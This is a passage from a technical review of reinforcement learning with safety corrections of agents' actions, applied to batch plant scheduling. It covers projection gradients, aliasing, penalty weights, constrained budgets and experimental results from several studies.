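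Since $Q^{\text{env}}(s,a)=Q^{\text{exec}}(s,\Phi(s,a))$, the chain rule makes the slope of $Q^{\text{env}}$ equal to $M$ times the slope of $Q^{\text{exec}}$, so the two updates are the same when the critics are exact. In practice the critics are neural networks trained on samples, and a network that estimates $Q^{\text{env}}$ seldom reproduces a perfectly flat region. Its leftover slope may point back towards the feasible set. When the correction is inside the policy, the software multiplies by $M$ exactly, which removes any slope in the lost direction however inaccurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues expect aliasing to do more damage in that arrangement for this reason.

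Both arrangements at least train the agent with the correction in place. Gros and colleagues show that correcting an agent's actions only after training can hurt performance, because the closest feasible action need not be the best one. For agents that choose actions by maximising a critic, they therefore recommend searching for the maximum within the feasible set instead of projecting the unrestricted maximum onto it.

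### What the two arrangements share

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value of every state is the same in both arrangements, because both allow the same behaviour. Any policy followed by the correction is itself a policy that chooses only feasible actions. Conversely, an agent can reproduce any feasible policy by proposing that policy's actions, because the correction leaves feasible actions unchanged. The theorem does not establish whether a learning algorithm will find the optimum.

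A second result concerns stochastic policies, which draw each proposal from a probability distribution. Many algorithms for such policies learn only the value $v(s)$ of each state and calculate the advantage of an action from what happened afterwards. *Generalised advantage estimation* does this with

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma v(s_{t+1})-v(s_t),$$

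where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly later steps lose weight. These formulas contain rewards and states but no action, so it makes no difference whether the algorithm regards the proposal or the executed batch as the action. If both arrangements also use the log-probability of the proposal, every update is identical, given the same starting parameters and settings. The designer then has no choice to make between them.

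However, aliasing remains. Proposals of 60 and 90 tonnes still have the same expected advantage, and the policy learns to propose less than 50 tonnes only from samples below 50.

### What survives with minimum batches?

These results assume that the feasible set is known, convex and never empty, and that the correction is an exact Euclidean projection. Markgraf and colleagues also compare updates only for algorithms that follow directly from the policy gradient theorem. They leave out two popular algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), because their additional modifications would need long derivations. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy, and SAC adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward.

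Either algorithm can still run with the correction inside the environment, since a plant with a correction is still a decision process. However, SAC's bonus for randomness may make aliasing worse. An agent can earn the bonus by spreading its proposals between 50 and 100 tonnes, even if it runs the same 50-tonne batch every time.

Minimum batch sizes break the convexity assumption, but the effect differs between results. The theorem on optimal values needs convexity only to make the projection unique, which a fixed tie-breaking rule also does. The proof also requires that the agent can propose every feasible action. In the batch plants of Ramanujam and colleagues, agents cannot propose to idle, so this condition fails and the best schedule may be out of reach.

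The result for stochastic policies survives intact, because its calculation uses nothing about the shape of the feasible set.

When many proposals lead to the same action, algorithms that differentiate through the projection are affected most. Suppose a batch must be zero or between 20 and 50 tonnes, and the agent may propose any size from zero. Projection sends proposals below 10 tonnes to zero and those between 10 and 20 to 20. Raising a proposal from 9.9 to 10.1 tonnes therefore starts a reactor, but the slope is zero on both sides of 10, so the derivative contains no information about the jump. An agent with a stochastic policy can still learn about it from sampled outcomes. With a mean proposal of 8 tonnes and a standard deviation of 5, about a third of its proposals start the reactor, and it can compare the results with those of idling. A critic trained on proposals can also help, since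 a neural network usually fits a slope across the jump.

### Tests without a remedy

Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a small robot past three obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used TD3, which trains a deterministic policy with a critic that takes actions as input, and A2C, which trains a stochastic policy with state values. They trained each combination 7 times and tested each trained agent on 10 episodes. These are the mean returns from their appendix, with the standard deviation and, in brackets, the average number of corrections per episode. Returns closer to zero are better.

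| Task | TD3, correction in environment | TD3, correction in policy | A2C, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 ± 7.2 (0.01) | −10.5 ± 7.4 (4.1) | −177.1 ± 31.3 (170.0) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 ± 6.8 (194.2) | −66.3 ± 16.8 (199.7) | −66.1 ± 20.1 (199.9) |
| Navigation | −34.2 ± 20.1 (83.9) | −51.3 ± 23.0 (81.7) | −19.5 ± 19.9 (56.9) |
| Building energy | −16.1 ± 8.8 (17.2) | −26.5 ± 19.3 (23.0) | −14.1 ± 7.9 (17.5) |

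With TD3, placing the correction in the environment was clearly better on average than placing it in the policy in three tasks. Several runs with the correction in the policy never converged, which explains much of their poor average. On the pendulum, the two placements performed similarly. The TD3 agents needed few corrections there, so little aliasing was left by the end. Differentiating through the projection also made training between 3.6 and 12.3 times slower.

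The A2C results match exactly in the two arrangements, as the theory predicts. A2C did poorly on the pendulum, with a return of −177 and 170 safeguard corrections per episode, while TD3 learned the same task with almost no corrections. On navigation, A2C did best. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of arrangement. The large standard deviations partly reflect different starting positions, and there were only seven runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

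Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in a simpler setting. For one fixed state of the quadrotor, they trained a critic and then let a policy follow the critic's gradient for 50 steps. Without correction, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. When the correction was part of the environment, the policy settled on an unsafe proposal that the projection mapped to a safe but suboptimal action. When the correction was part of the policy, the policy improved along the edge of the safe set but never moved into the interior. In the navigation task, it eventually got stuck at a corner.

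None of the four tasks involves minimum batches or reactors that compete for stock. The loss of direction along a stock limit should carry over to plants with these features, because it follows from the geometry. The amount of return a plant would lose depends on how often its best batches lie inside the limits, and it cannot be estimated from these experiments.

### Which log-probability should the update use?

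The policy gradient for a stochastic policy contains the log-probability of the action. After a correction, this could be the proposed action or the executed one, and using the wrong one biases learning.

The simplest correct update combines the log-probability of the proposed action with the advantage of the executed action. Gros and colleagues prove that this update remains unbiased. Their proof replaces the projection with a smooth, invertible approximation, so the log-probability of the executed action equals that of the proposal plus a term for how much the correction stretches or squeezes the action space. That term does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. The result still holds as the approximation approaches the true projection.

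It is a mistake to put the executed batch into the formula for the proposal's distribution. Suppose the agent draws proposals from a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, and the cap is 50. The *score*, which is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean, equals the value entered in the formula minus the mean, divided by the variance of 100. If the score and the advantage are both positive, the update raises the mean.

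| Proposal (t) | Executed batch (t) | Score of the proposal | Score with the executed batch in its place | Score from the probability of reaching the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 60 | 50 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.029 |
| 90 | 50 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.029 |
| Average over all proposals | | 0 | −0.108 | 0 |

Correct scores average zero, so an error that raises or lowers every advantage by the same amount cancels out. When the formula uses the executed batch, the average is −0.108 and the error no longer cancels. If the critic underestimates every return, all advantages look positive and the update pushes the mean down, while overestimating them pushes it up, regardless of which batch is better.

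The last column comes from an older idea. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, observed that the scores of 60 and 90 tonnes differ even though the plant does the same thing. This difference is pure noise. They replace the density of a clipped proposal with the total probability of all proposals beyond the limit. If $\beta$ is the upper limit and $F_\theta$ is the cumulative distribution of proposals, the update for any proposal at or above $\beta$ uses

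$$\nabla_\theta \log\left(1-F_\theta(\beta)\right).$$

This is the true log-probability that the plant runs exactly $\beta$. Fujita and Maeda prove that the estimate has the same average as the ordinary one and that its variance is never higher.

They tested it in 10 simulated control environments with PPO and TRPO, an earlier related algorithm, using 50 training runs per combination. According to the p-values in their results table, the improvement was significant in 7 environments with PPO and 4 with TRPO, although their text gives 3 and 7. In longer training on the hardest walking task, the average return over training rose from 3,107 to 3,650 with PPO and from 2,744 to 3,353 with TRPO. The benefit shrank when proposals rarely left the allowed range or when each update used many samples. The method never became standard, and *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization*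 (2023) lists it as a less frequently used modification.

Fujita and Maeda's method would suit the batch plants of Ramanujam and colleagues well. The plants' correction clips each task separately to a limit that depends only on the state, and Fujita and Maeda's proof covers such limits if the policy draws each number independently. The same reasoning applies to cancelled batches. When a unit is busy, every proposal is corrected to zero, so the executed action is zero with probability one and the correct score is also zero. The ordinary score is nonzero and adds noise to the update. In the version with task-unit pairs, six of the nine outputs belong to forbidden pairs and add this noise in every period.

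The formula is harder to extend to a joint projection, where the update needs the total probability of a whole ray or wedge of proposals. Markgraf and colleagues note that no general closed formula exists for this probability. Scoring the proposal instead is always possible, but noisier.

### Which action should the replay buffer store?

TD3 and similar algorithms train the critic on random samples from a *replay buffer*, which stores the state, action, reward and next state from past steps. The stored actions must be the same kind that the critic evaluates. If the correction is part of the environment, the buffer should hold proposals, and the algorithm should evaluate the critic at proposals. If the correction is part of the policy, the buffer should hold executed actions, and the algorithm must also project the policy's next action before using the critic to estimate future return.

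A common approach stores executed actions but evaluates the critic at uncorrected proposals. In the example, the critic is trained only on batches of up to 50 tonnes in that state, so its slope at 80 is an extrapolation. If return rises up to 50 tonnes, the network will probably extend the rise and push the proposal towards 100. If return falls before 50, the extrapolated slope may happen to push the proposal back. In either case, the data include no larger batches in that state that could correct the network when it is wrong.

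In *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) compared this mixture with training the critic on proposals. They trained TD3 on simulated robots under 12 sets of limits, with 10 runs each. Training the critic on proposals gave a higher average return in 9 of the 12 cases, sometimes several times higher. In the other three, the mixture led by less than 2%. They point out that earlier studies had used the mixture as their baseline, which made more elaborate methods look better than they were.

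A buffer can also contain both kinds of record, for instance if a simulator logs proposals and a real plant logs only the batches it ran. A critic of proposals can still learn correctly from the plant's records if the reward has no sanitisation penalty. If the agent proposed 80 tonnes and the plant ran 50, a record of 50 is accurate, because a proposal of 50 would have had the same result. With a penalty, the record is wrong, because its reward includes a penalty for a 30-tonne correction that a proposal of 50 would not have needed. The critic then receives two different rewards for the same action in the same state, and its estimate reflects a mix of the two.

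If the critic is meant to value executed actions, storing the proposed action instead gives it wrong training data. When a proposed 80-tonne batch is corrected to 50 tonnes, the result of running 50 is recorded as the result of running 80. The error can spread to states in which the plant could run 80 tonnes.

Cancelled batches cause a different problem. In Ramanujam and colleagues' plants, the log would record a cancelled batch as zero, an action the agent cannot propose. A critic trained on such logs to value proposals learns the value of zero but nothing about the proposals that led to the cancellation.

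### A remedy that avoids the derivative

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. Their simplest example is a network whose action must not be negative. The projection replaces every negative output with zero, so if the output is −3, a small change to the network leaves the action at zero and the gradient is zero. They expected the problem to be worst early in training, when proposals tend to be far from feasible.

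Their remedy borrows from the Frank-Wolfe method, a classical way to optimise within a convex set. For each sampled state, the algorithm projects the proposal to a feasible action $y$ and calculates the critic's slope there. It finds the feasible action $c$ that lies furthest in the direction of that slope, then moves a small step from $y$ towards $c$ to get a reference action:

$$\tilde a = y+\alpha\,(c-y).$$

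Finally, it adjusts the network to bring its proposal closer to $\tilde a$, as in ordinary regression. The derivative of the projection never appears.

In the example with a cap of 50 tonnes and a best batch of 30, suppose the agent proposes 80. Projection gives 50, where the critic's value falls as the batch grows, so $c$ is the minimum batch of 20. With $\alpha=0.05$, the reference is 48.5 tonnes, and the update pulls the proposal down from 80 towards it. If the best batch were larger than 50, the reference would be 50 and the proposal would still come down. The regression therefore gives the agent a reason to lower its proposal that it otherwise lacked, but it relies on convexity. If the unit may also idle, a step from 20 tonnes towards zero gives a reference of 19, which the reactor cannot run.

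Lin and colleagues tested the Frank-Wolfe method on bike sharing, network traffic and simulated robots, with five runs per task. Bike sharing is the task most like dividing up stock, since the agent distributes 150 bikes among five stations that hold up to 35 each. On this task, the Frank-Wolfe method achieved a return of −15,132, compared with −16,123 for plain projection and −16,686 for differentiating through the projection, where the gradient was close to zero for most of training. On the network task, it scored 13,771, compared with 1,514 for plain projection and 1,668 for differentiating through the projection.

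The comparison with plain projection is weaker evidence than the gap suggests. Lin and colleagues explain that the baseline's critic was trained on feasible actions, while the algorithm mostly evaluated the critic's slope at infeasible ones. Kasaura and colleagues later tested this combination separately. The first two rows below show their results for two of the robot limits that Lin and colleagues had used. All three methods use TD3's techniques, and higher returns are better.

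| Robot and limit | Critic trained on executed actions, evaluated at proposals | Critic trained on proposals | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, total torque | −4.65 | 17.81 | 19.70 |
| Running robot, total power | 6,062 | 8,255 | 6,213 |
| Hopping robot, power and torque | 987 | 3,179 | 1,785 |
| Walking robot, power and torque | 856 | 3,959 | 3,408 |

The Frank-Wolfe method kept an advantage on the two-joint arm, where it was the best of the TD3 variants. On the other three robots, most or all of its lead over the mixture disappeared once the baseline's critic was trained on proposals. The Frank-Wolfe method also needs much more computing time because it solves optimisation problems for every sampled state during training, while training on proposals needs a projection only when the simulator executes an action.

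Differentiating through the projection also did better in these tests than Lin and colleagues' results suggest. On the two-joint arm it reached 19.12, close to the Frank-Wolfe method, so the zero-gradient problem does not always ruin learning. But it was slow and did not clearly outperform methods that need less computation. Kasaura and colleagues recommend starting with SAC and a critic trained on proposals, a combination that ranked among the top three in most of their tests.

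## What does the sanitisation penalty change, and how large should it be?

A penalty on the correction gap restores the training signal that action aliasing removes. Proposals of 60 and 90 tonnes may still both run as 50, but the second now receives a larger penalty. The agent can then lower its proposal to 50 in small steps, and from there the ordinary reward indicates whether an even smaller batch would be better. However, training no longer maximises the plant's profit alone. An agent can reduce the penalty by learning where the limits are or by staying well away from them, and the penalty's weight affects which it learns.

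### Fixed, absolute and squared charges

If $a$ is the proposed batch, the correction gap is $g=\max(a-50,0)$. A fixed penalty equals $k$ whenever $g$ is positive, an absolute penalty equals $\kappa g$, and a squared penalty equals $wg^2$.

The fixed charge changes only when a proposal crosses the 50-tonne cap, so lowering a proposal from 90 to 89 tonnes does not reduce it. The absolute charge falls by $\kappa$ for each tonne removed, however far the proposal is from the cap. The squared charge has slope $2wg$, which is $80w$ per tonne at a proposal of 90 tonnes but only $2w$ per tonne at 51.

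For several batches, the squared charge suits projection well. If $\Phi(a)$ is the closest point to $a$ in a convex feasible set, then

$$\nabla_a\,\|a-\Phi(a)\|_2^2 = 2\,(a-\Phi(a)).$$

When two tasks share 60 tonnes of stock, projection turns proposals of 50 and 30 tonnes into 40 and 20. The penalty's slope is then $(20,20)$, so it lowers both proposals equally. The reward is flat in this direction. The penalty doesn't change the split between the tasks, which training on the reward can still improve.

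Cancelled batches fit this scheme less well. In the batch plants of Ramanujam and colleagues, a proposal of 80 tonnes for a busy reactor is cancelled, which leaves a gap of 80, while a proposal cut from 80 to 50 has a gap of 30. Squaring the gaps makes the first penalty about seven times the second, although the size of a proposal for a busy reactor has no effect on the plant. The same network makes proposals in every state, so penalising large proposals for busy reactors may also shrink those for free ones. Ramanujam and colleagues use the absolute gap, which reduces the ratio to less than three.

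### How heavy is too heavy?

Suppose the reward equals the executed batch in tonnes, the cap is 50, and the agent draws proposals from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 5. With a squared charge, the agent maximises

$$J(m)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min(a,50)\right]-w\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(a-50,0)^2\right].$$

Raising the mean slightly raises every proposal by the same amount. The executed batch grows only if the proposal was below 50, so the slope of the first term is the probability of that. Differentiating the second term as well gives

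$$\frac{dJ}{dm}=P(a<50)-2w\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(a-50,0)\right].$$

Without a penalty, only the first term remains, and it is always positive. The mean therefore keeps rising indefinitely, but more and more slowly. The slope is 0.5 at a mean of 50, 0.02 at 60 and 0.00003 at 70. In practice, the upper end of the network's output range would stop the rise.

With a penalty, the slope falls steadily as $m$ rises, so there is one best mean. To put it at exactly 50, note that half the proposals then lie below the cap and the average excess is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 1.995 tonnes. Setting the slope to zero gives

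$$w=\frac{0.5}{2\times 1.995}\approx 0.125.$$

Solving the same equation numerically for other weights gives these results:

| Weight $w$ | Best mean proposal (t) | Proposals above the cap | Average gap (t) | Average executed batch (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.8 | 88% | 6.1 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 52.2 | 67% | 3.3 | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 50.0 | 50% | 2.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.5 | 46.6 | 25% | 0.7 | 45.9 |
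| 1 | 45.0 | 16% | 0.4 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 43.5 | 10% | 0.2 | 43.3 |

Many engineers switch off the random exploration after training and use the policy's mean action. The agents with penalty weights up to 0.125 would then all produce 50 tonnes, because the correction trims any excess. The agent with a weight of 1 would produce 45 tonnes, 10% less, in a state where the largest batch is best.

The loss comes from the noise. An agent that could propose exactly 50 tonnes would do so under any positive weight, because a larger proposal would be penalised and a smaller one would lose product. With a standard deviation of 1 tonne instead of 5, the best mean at a weight of 1 is 49.8. A heavy penalty therefore does less harm if exploration shrinks during training and the agent has time to adjust. Even without exploration, a network won't match the cap exactly in every state. These errors have much the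 same effect as noise, so the agent's mean proposal will probably stay slightly below the cap.

The critical weight also depends on units. If a tonne earns $p$ units of money and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, it is

$$w=\frac{p\sqrt{2\pi}}{4\sigma}\approx 0.63\,\frac{p}{\sigma}.$$

A weight that works for one product can be too heavy for a cheaper one. For the absolute charge, the slope is $p\,P(a<50)-\kappa\,P(a>50)$, so at the best mean a share $p/(p+\kappa)$ of proposals exceeds the cap, whatever the standard deviation. This share is half when $\kappa$ equals the value of a tonne. When $\kappa$ is four times that value, the share falls to a fifth and the best mean in the example is 45.8 tonnes.

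A fixed charge can also put the best mean at 50, with $k$ about 6.27. The three forms then agree on the target, but they differ greatly in how strongly they pull towards it. The table shows the slope $dJ/dm$ for each, with a positive number pushing the mean up:

| Mean proposal (t) | No penalty | Fixed, $k=6.27$ | Absolute, $\kappa=1$ | Squared, $w=0.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
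| 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.16 | −0.14 | −0.68 | −1.20 |
| 60 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.95 | −2.49 |
| 90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −10.03 |

At a mean of 90, the fixed penalty gives the agent no usable direction because it is the same for practically every proposal. The squared penalty gives a strong direction, but at that mean it is about 200 per period, four times the largest possible reward. Penalties that large can dominate the critic's training early on, when many proposals are far from feasible. The absolute penalty avoids both problems, so it is a reasonable default for batch sizes when nothing else is known.

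### In the reward or in a separate cost?

A penalty in the reward has a fixed price. The designer decides that a tonne of correction costs, say, 2 units of money, and the agent trades it against sales. In a CMDP, the designer chooses a budget instead, and the algorithm finds the price. A Lagrangian method maximises the reward minus a multiplier $\mu$ times the cost, and adjusts the multiplier as training proceeds:

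$$\mu \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \mu+\eta\,(\hat C-d)\right),$$

where $\hat C$ is the measured cost, $d$ the budget and $\eta$ a step size. The price rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while it is below.

In the worked example, suppose the budget allows an average absolute gap of 1 tonne per period between the proposed and executed batches. The multiplier would settle near 2.2, with a mean proposal of 47.5 tonnes and an average executed batch of 46.5. With a budget of 10 tonnes, the mean proposal could rise to about 60 before the multiplier had any lasting effect. A loose budget therefore permits the drift that the penalty is supposed to prevent, whereas a penalty with a fixed rate applies from the first tonne of the gap.

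Ramanujam and colleagues present explicit cost signals as an advance over earlier suites of operations-research problems, which penalise violations in the reward or end the episode. Explicit signals have a clear advantage for overflows and other breaches, because a plant manager can more easily name a tolerable number of breaches than a penalty for each. The advantage is smaller for the correction gap. The plant never runs the scheduler's uncorrected proposals, so its manager has no natural limit on how many tonnes they may differ from the corrected actions.

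#### A budget that no schedule can meet

In the batch plants, even the lowest network output corresponds to a minimum batch, so the proposed and executed actions always differ when the reactor is busy. Suppose a plant has a single task with a minimum batch of 20 tonnes, a processing time of two periods and plenty of input. Over 30 periods, the reactor starts 15 batches and is busy in the other 15 periods. The simulator cancels at least 20 tonnes in each busy period, or at least 300 tonnes in total. With a penalty of 0.1 per tonne, every policy therefore incurs a total penalty of at least 30.

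With a budget of 25, the multiplier then rises forever. Each update adds at least $5\eta$, so with a step size of 0.01 the multiplier reaches 50 or more after 1,000 updates. Each tonne of correction now reduces the reward by 5 units. If a tonne of product adds 1 unit, the best policy exceeds the cap in only one proposal in six, and it becomes more cautious with every further update, giving up production for a budget it can't meet. In the resource-task plant, four algorithms had the same cost of 71 against a budget of 25, which may reflect a floor of this kind.

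The same unavoidable 300 tonnes would do little harm as a penalty in the reward, because subtracting a constant does not change which policy is best. In a CMDP, the designer can raise the budget above this unavoidable amount. A cleaner solution is to measure the gap between the agent's proposal and the nearest proposal it could have made with the same result. The penalty for a busy reactor would then be zero when the agent proposes the minimum batch.

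#### Tonnes added to breaches

Adding overflow periods and tonnes of correction into a single cost also affects which policy the algorithm selects. With a coefficient of 1 per tonne, an agent whose tank overflows in 25 of the 30 periods has the same cost as one with 25 tonnes of corrections and no overflows. Both just meet the budget of 25, so the constraint does not favour the second agent. If the engineer recorded batches in kilograms without changing the coefficient, the second agent's cost would rise to 25,000.

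Dividing each gap by the task's batch range makes it independent of units, but the weight of a gap relative to an overflow is still arbitrary. Constraining the two separately, each with its own limit, avoids having to choose that weight. The limit on overflows can be near zero, while corrections can have a generous limit or none.

### Three remedies on four control tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested penalties on their four simulated tasks, using the squared Euclidean gap and weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. When the correction is part of the environment, they add the penalty to the reward. When it is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot help in the same way, because differentiating through the projection still removes the gradient along the lost direction. For that case, they tried two remedies that act on the uncorrected proposal.

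The *per-sample loss* adds the squared gap directly to the quantity that the policy update minimises. It needs no extra learning, but it considers only the present correction and stops acting once the proposal reaches the limit. The *penalty critic* is a second network that estimates the discounted sum of all future charges, $Q^{\text{pen}}(s,a)$, for each proposal. The policy update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\,M(s)\,\nabla_y Q^{\text{exec}}(s,y)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q^{\text{pen}}(s,a)\right].$$

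The Jacobian $M$ appears only in the first term, so the second term can push the proposal in the direction that the projection removes. Because the penalty critic accounts for future penalties, it can also move the proposal well inside the limits if that prevents later corrections. The paper introduced this remedy.

These are the mean returns for TD3, the algorithm with a deterministic policy. Where a cell has four numbers, they are in order from the smallest weight to the largest. Returns closer to zero are better.

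| Task | In environment, no penalty | In environment, penalty in reward | In policy, no remedy | In policy, per-sample loss | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2, −29.3, −23.3, −45.5 | −10.5 | −8.1, −8.8, −8.3, −8.5 | −8.7, −7.6, −9.6, −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −49.8, −43.8, −43.3, −42.8 | −66.3 | −66.9, −59.1, −50.0, −49.3 | −62.5, −53.5, −54.2, −44.3 |
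| Navigation | −34.2 | −34.2, −32.7, −39.1, −48.1 | −51.3 | −26.3, −26.1, −28.2, −28.9 | −31.7, −31.0, −36.1, −42.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7, −20.0, −23.1, −20.9 | −26.5 | −21.6, −15.6, −13.6, −18.4 | −14.6, −12.7, −14.4, −12.6 |

The penalty in the reward clearly helped only on the quadrotor, where the unpenalised agent needed a correction in almost every step. On the pendulum, the unpenalised agent already needed almost no corrections, and every penalty weight made the return worse. In navigation, a weight of 0.5 helped slightly, but a weight of 2 did considerable harm. The shortest path runs close to the obstacles, and a large penalty discourages the agent from taking it.

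The two remedies inside the policy, the per-sample loss and the penalty critic, both did better than no remedy in nearly every case. The per-sample loss was best for navigation, where the best action usually lies on the limit itself, and the penalty critic did better on the other three tasks. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that, for TD3, one of the two always matched or beat adding the penalty to the reward. That comparison uses the best of four weights for each method, which favours methods whose results vary a lot between weights. The standard deviations are also often larger than the differences between methods.

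With the remedies inside the policy, training still took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long as with the correction in the environment. A penalty in the reward added no measurable time. For a batch plant with many simulated episodes, the same computing time could instead be used to try several reward weights.

With A2C, which has a stochastic policy, adding the penalty to the reward greatly improved results on the pendulum task at small weights. The return rose from −177.1 to −24.6 at a weight of 0.5, then fell back to −156.4 at a weight of 2. With the per-sample loss, the return was about −7.5 at all four weights, probably because this loss applies to the mean of the distribution, while the reward penalty applies to each noisy sample. In the 50-tonne example, a squared penalty of weight 1 on the mean alone gives a best mean of 50.2 tonnes, compared with 45.0 when the penalty applies to the samples.

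In navigation, no remedy helped A2C. Its return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −56.1 with a penalty weight of 2 in the reward. For building energy, the reward penalty slightly raised the return, from −14.1 to −13.4 at best. The per-sample results for that task are unusable because the A2C and TD3 figures are identical at every weight. One set is probably a copying error, so the TD3 entries for the per-sample loss in the last row of the table are also in doubt.

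### Does a proportional charge beat a constant one?

Markgraf and colleagues write that agents with proportional penalties often outperform those with constant penalties or none, citing two earlier studies. Those studies give good evidence that a proportional penalty beats no penalty, but much weaker evidence that it beats a constant one.

Markgraf and Althoff (2023), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Price-Based Demand Response*, trained five simulated households to run their batteries and heating as electricity prices changed. A safety layer searched for a feasible plan for the rest of the day and changed each decision as little as possible. They compared training with and without a penalty proportional to the correction, for two versions of the PPO algorithm. In MAPPO, the critic uses information from the whole community during training, while in IPPO each household learns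 from its own observations.

| Training | Corrections | Community cost | Peak load |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no penalty | 446 | 6,799 | 29.1 |
| MAPPO, proportional penalty | 48 | 6,643 | 20.9 |
| IPPO, no penalty | 408 | 6,798 | 26.4 |
| IPPO, proportional penalty | 98 | 6,704 | 22.5 |
| Optimum with perfect knowledge | – | 6,564 | 18.4 |

The penalty removed two-thirds of MAPPO's excess cost over the optimum and about 40% of IPPO's. These figures come from the best models from six training runs each, all on one January day, so the typical benefit may be smaller. This workshop paper has no agent with a constant penalty, and Markgraf and colleagues cite the conference version for that comparison.

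In the other study, *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO agents to fly a small Crazyflie quadrotor along a figure-eight, with a predictive safety filter correcting the agents' actions. They object that a constant penalty ignores how unsafe the proposed action was. They chose to penalise the squared gap between the proposed and corrected actions because it gave the best results in their experiments, but they report no figures for the alternatives.

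Their hardware tests compared agents trained with the filter to baselines trained without it. They trained the filtered agents in simulation with a squared penalty and safe starting positions, then flew each on the real drone five times. One baseline received a constant penalty in training for each broken limit, and another received none. Out of a maximum of 375, the filtered agents scored 314.2, 316.1 and 305.5 at penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. The baseline with the constant penalty scored 311.7, and the one with no penalty scored 263.5. The best agent beat the constant-penalty baseline by 4.4 points, but this gap cannot be credited to the form of the penalty because the two also differ in the filter and the starting positions.

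A constant penalty can work. In the comparison by Krasowski and colleagues, the penalty, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe as constant, gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections for both projection and replacement, averaged over five algorithms. It also outperformed the average of the agents without any safeguard. The main argument for a penalty that grows with the gap between proposed and corrected actions is therefore its slope far from the limit, which matters most when proposals start far outside the limit.

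### The correction gap as a measure of its own

Even if corrections carry no penalty, the gap between proposed and corrected actions is worth recording during training and operation. A large gap means that the correction rule determines part of the schedule. If the agent always proposes 100 tonnes and the stock always caps the batch, the rule in effect sets every batch size, and the return is weak evidence of what the agent has learned.

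Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this reliance by removing the filter from trained agents in simulation, where the highest possible return is 250:

| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The first three agents look almost the same with the filter, but the first two fail at the task without it. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowers the return by 1.6% and makes the average return the same with or without the filter, though results vary more between runs without it. Agents at every weight still broke limits once the filter was removed, so a heavier penalty cannot replace correcting the actions.

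A chemical plant cannot remove the correction in the same sense, because a reactor cannot process material it doesn't have. But engineers may change the correction rule, and how much that matters depends on the gap between the actions the agent proposes and those the plant executes. If the cap is 50 tonnes and the agent proposes 51, clipping runs 50 tonnes, while a fallback that idles the reactor runs none. If the agent proposes 50 or less, both rules leave the proposal unchanged. A policy with no gap behaves identically under clipping, proportional scaling, replacement and projection, provided they enforce the same limits.

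The number of corrections and their size can change in different directions. In the navigation task of Markgraf and colleagues, A2C needed 57 corrections per episode without a penalty and 100 with a penalty weight of 1 or 2. A squared penalty can be smaller for many tiny corrections than for a few large ones, which may explain part of the increase. It is therefore better to log both number and size for each limit. Frequent small cuts at one tank suggest the agent has roughly learned that limit, whereas frequent cancellations suggest it ignores which reactors are busy.

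Krasowski and colleagues found that fewer corrections often went with higher reward, so a shrinking gap between proposed and executed actions is usually a good sign. But in the building-energy task, a TD3 agent learned to stay within the limits by running the building worse. With the correction made in the environment, giving the penalty a weight of 1 in the reward cut corrections from 17.2 per episode to zero but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1.

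A batch agent can do the same by proposing minimum batches. If the minimum batch is 20 tonnes and the stocks can feed up to 50, proposals of 20 and 50 tonnes both have no gap. The gap also covers only the limits that the correction checks, so an agent can overfill a product tank without being corrected. To tell a good schedule from an overly cautious one, engineers need the executed schedule's return without the penalty, along with the gap and the number of broken limits.

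## How well do agents trained this way schedule?

Agents trained this way did badly on the two batch plants of Ramanujam and colleagues. None of the eight algorithms kept its cost within the budget, and the best reward was about −10, compared with 364 for the solver's schedule. However, the simulator may make the budget impossible to meet, so these results are weak evidence against reinforcement learning itself. Agents came much closer to the optimum on several other problems in the suite, and so did agents in other studies of batch plants.

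### Eight algorithms on one small plant

The resource-task (RTN) plant has three raw materials, two intermediates, two products, three tasks, three units and two utilities. Demand is fixed in advance for all 30 periods. The state-task (STN) case describes the same plant in a different format, which gives the agent's network nine outputs instead of three. In the first preprint, Gurobi's optimum is 363.78 for both cases. The problem is small for a solver, since three tasks over 30 periods need only 90 yes-or-no start variables.

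The algorithms come from OmniSafe, an open-source library for constrained reinforcement learning:

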